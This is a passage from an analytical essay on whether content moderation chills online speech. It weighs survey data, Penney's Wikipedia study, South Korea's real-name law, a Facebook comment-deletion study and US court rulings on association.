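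Penney's respondents answered questions about hypothetical legal threats, and they may have exaggerated how careful they would be. More recent surveys measure actual fears, but not specifically fears about moderation. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) reports a Freedom Forum survey of 813 Americans in August 2025, in which 65% said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were violence (42%), tension with family and friends (37%) and how others would see them (33%). When asked about government punishment or retaliation, 27% said it made them afraid to post controversial thoughts online. Fear was more common among young adults (82%) than baby boomers (58%).

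Calvert does not list platforms' moderation rules among the main reasons people feel inhibited. The survey shows that many Americans feel inhibited, but it is not evidence that moderators cause most of that inhibition.

### Fewer readers for articles about terrorism

Records of behavior avoid the problem of exaggerated survey answers. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney's 2016 study counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" from January 2012 to August 2014. Their combined monthly average fell from 2.78 million views before the revelations to 2.25 million after, a drop of about 19%.

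A simple average can mislead if traffic was already falling, so Penney also fitted a trend line to the months before June 2013 and measured how far views departed from it afterwards. In his first model, views fell immediately by about 995,000, a third of May's total. In later models, the long-term trend also appeared to have turned downward.

Penney's study had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once. He compared the articles with others about security and with Wikipedia's most popular pages, which helps, but 32 monthly totals is a small sample. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would make the later fall look larger.

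He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint. That answer would not have led one to expect readership to fall by a fifth, so people can understate their caution as well as exaggerate it. However, the study concerns reading, and people who stop reading about dirty bombs don't necessarily stop speaking.

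### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea came closest to a national experiment on identifying speakers. From July 2007, it required websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. Users could still appear under a nickname, but the authorities could trace them. The law followed several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

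Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two political forums. One let people post under nicknames, and the other had always displayed real names, so the law should have changed little there. They also checked the same months of 2006 to account for seasonal differences.

On the nickname forum, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. In the same period a year earlier, it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. The share hardly changed on the real-name forum. A regulator's study found a smaller effect across internet forums, where malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later (Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012)).

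In the first three weeks after the law took effect, daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388, but the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months, which included a presidential election, both numbers rose well above their earlier levels. Cho and Kim conclude that the law had no lasting effect on overall participation.

Totals can hide departures because newcomers replace the people who leave. Of those who had used the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after it. In 2006 the equivalent figure was 37%. On the real-name forum, the share who returned rose from 43% to 54%. The loss on the nickname forum was concentrated among people who had posted only once, while heavy users became more active. This fits the formula, which predicts that people who care least about posting should give up first. The forty residents, most of whom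 seldom post about politics, are more like the people who left than those who stayed.

Three people challenged the law in the Constitutional Court after YouTube's Korean site and two news sites refused to let them comment anonymously, according to the English text of the decision published by Open Net Korea (2023). The court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012, and Lee reports that the judges thought it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment. Cho and Kim counted posts and swear words, not criticism of the government, so their figures don't contradict the court. Users can avoid particular subjects while posting just as much.

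### After Facebook deletes a comment

The best evidence on automated enforcement comes from Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West's *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022). They studied 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, so the team had data that outsiders rarely get.

A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted those above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. Comments just below and just above the higher threshold were nearly alike, so any difference in what the commenters did next probably came from the deletion.

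The score did not fully determine whether a comment was deleted, since users could report a low-scoring comment and other systems could leave a high-scoring one up. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 40 percentage points, and users whose comments scored just above it wrote two fewer comments on average, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 2 / 0.4, or five fewer comments.

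| | Change after 7 days | Change after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| First offense (warning): comments and posts written | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| First offense: later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Repeat offense (24-hour suspension): comments and posts written | −3.4 (not significant) | −9.8 (not significant) |
| Repeat offense: later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | −0.11 | −0.28 |

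Commenters just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, so a first deletion cut activity by roughly a third. Most of the drop in activity had faded within a month, but people still broke the rules less often. This looks more like the deterrence a rule is meant to produce than a chilling effect, and it fits a small L, since a commenter loses one comment and gets a warning after a first deletion.

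Even so, the study can't rule out a chill on particular kinds of speech. It did not check whether each deletion was correct, so its average combines people who made threats with people whose jokes Facebook misread. Someone whose joke was misread may write as much as before but stop joking. Some users also learn to avoid the classifier with coded words, such as "unalive" for "kill". In these data, they would look like people who had learned to obey the rule. If a platform flags a resident because of her contacts, she can't avoid detection this way, because rewording her objection to the data center doesn't change whom she knows.

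The data on suspensions are largely inconclusive. The 28-day estimate for repeat offenders ranges from 42 fewer comments to 22 more, and the researchers excluded the 24 hours of suspension from the count. Longer bans are even harder to study this way, because a person whose account is gone has no later activity to measure. Researchers would have to look for an effect on speech among the person's friends, who still have accounts and know what happened.

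Deleting a comment also changed what other people wrote. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, the other participants later wrote roughly seven fewer comments, and Facebook hid or deleted about 0.9 fewer of their comments. Facebook doesn't show them that a comment was deleted, so they can't have been reacting to the penalty. They probably had less to argue about. A drop in comments is therefore not always evidence of fear.

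Human moderators seem to have a similar effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users broke the forum's rules less often after having content removed, and in one of the two analyses they also became more engaged. But the researchers warn that overzealous moderation could drive people away.

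### Letters from people who lost accounts

In early 2026, the Oversight Board received at least 750 public comments after asking about fairness to people whose accounts Meta disables. The comments help fill the gap in evidence on permanent bans, though only as testimony. One commenter had lost an Instagram account more than 15 years old over copyright complaints that the rights holder later withdrew. Another got a Facebook account back after Meta admitted that it had wrongly flagged a post as child exploitation, but Meta never reopened the linked Instagram account.

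A third writer, whose comment is also on the Oversight Board's site, could think of only one reason why Meta had disabled his Facebook account. He had once run an advocacy group, defunct since about 2018. He lost years of messages with his wife. Meta never confirmed his guess, so his comment isn't evidence that it penalized him for running the group. The comment does show that people who get no reason for a penalty may supply one themselves. Someone who still runs an old group may close it after reading his comment, whatever Meta's real reason was.

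The letter writers chose to come forward, most had a grievance, and nobody checked their stories. They complain about bans rather than self-censorship, and people silenced by fear are unlikely to write to a public website about it. The letters therefore help estimate how much a person loses when they lose an account, and suggest that the figure of 500 is not absurd, but they can't show how many others have gone quiet.

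### Silence caused by other users

Speakers, like moderators, can frighten others into silence, as Billy Counterman's messages to Coles Whalen showed. Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025; abstract on LexBlog) argues that people who fear for their physical safety because of a speaker often say less, or say it differently, just as speakers do when they fear the government. *The Silencing Effect*, a survey of more than 4,000 social media users by the anti-disinformation campaign Deadly Disinformation, attributes silence to both abuse and fear of the consequences of speaking out. The campaign wants stricter enforcement, so its emphasis is predictable, but violence was also the most common fear in the Freedom Forum survey.

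Users seem to accept the trade-off. Most of the roughly 13,500 people surveyed in ten countries in late 2024 preferred some moderation (University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*).

The formula can include this second fear. If h is the chance that a post will attract serious abuse and A is the harm the abuse does, a person posts if

v > p × L + h × A

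The next table uses hypothetical figures. Abuse does 5 units of harm to its target, and a week's suspension does 20 units of harm to an innocent user. Stricter policies remove more abusers.

| Policy | Chance of abuse | Expected cost of abuse | Expected cost of a wrongful penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Remove abusive posts | 6% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
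| Suspend abusers for a week | 4% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Close abusers' accounts permanently | 2% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With these figures, permanent closure silences more people than doing nothing, and temporary suspension works best. If the harm to the target is set at 50 instead of 5, the totals become 5.00, 3.01, 2.02 and 1.50, and permanent closure works best. A platform could therefore reasonably close accounts over death threats and stalking but not over rude replies to a post about a data center. The ranking of the policies also depends on how many abusers each one deters, and perhaps none would deter a man who opens a new account whenever someone blocks him.

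Flooding by fake accounts discourages speech in a different way, by making it less worthwhile. A resident has less reason to comment if she thinks that nobody will find her comment among hundreds of generated ones, or that the council will take her for a bot. How often this happens probably depends on the operation. The suspected Chinese accounts that Linvill traced on X got no engagement, so they are unlikely to have crowded anyone out, but forty fake neighbors in a town's Facebook group could.

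### Association and inferred intent

None of the studies above tests whether people fall silent because a platform might infer their intent or penalize them for their associates. In the closest result, 76% of respondents said they would be more careful after a friend received a legal notice. But that notice was a warning about the friend's own illegal downloading, and did not suggest that knowing the friend was a risk. The Korean law identified speakers without judging their motives or contacts, and Facebook deleted the comments for their content.

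Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning users to three groups and telling each group a different reason why a platform closes accounts: forbidden words, a suspected purpose, or links to a bad network. They would state the same penalty and error rate to every group, then invite the users to post something or join a local campaign. Any difference between the groups would come from the reason for the penalty.

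American courts have had to rule on association without such evidence, and they have been inconsistent. According to *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never set a test for when a claim of chilled speech is enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) and *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it ruled that people who said government surveillance had inhibited them could not sue, because a "subjective chill" was not a sufficient injury. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their large donors, although the state kept the names secret. They thought the requirement would discourage people from associating with the charities. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had not required the charities to show that it discouraged anyone.
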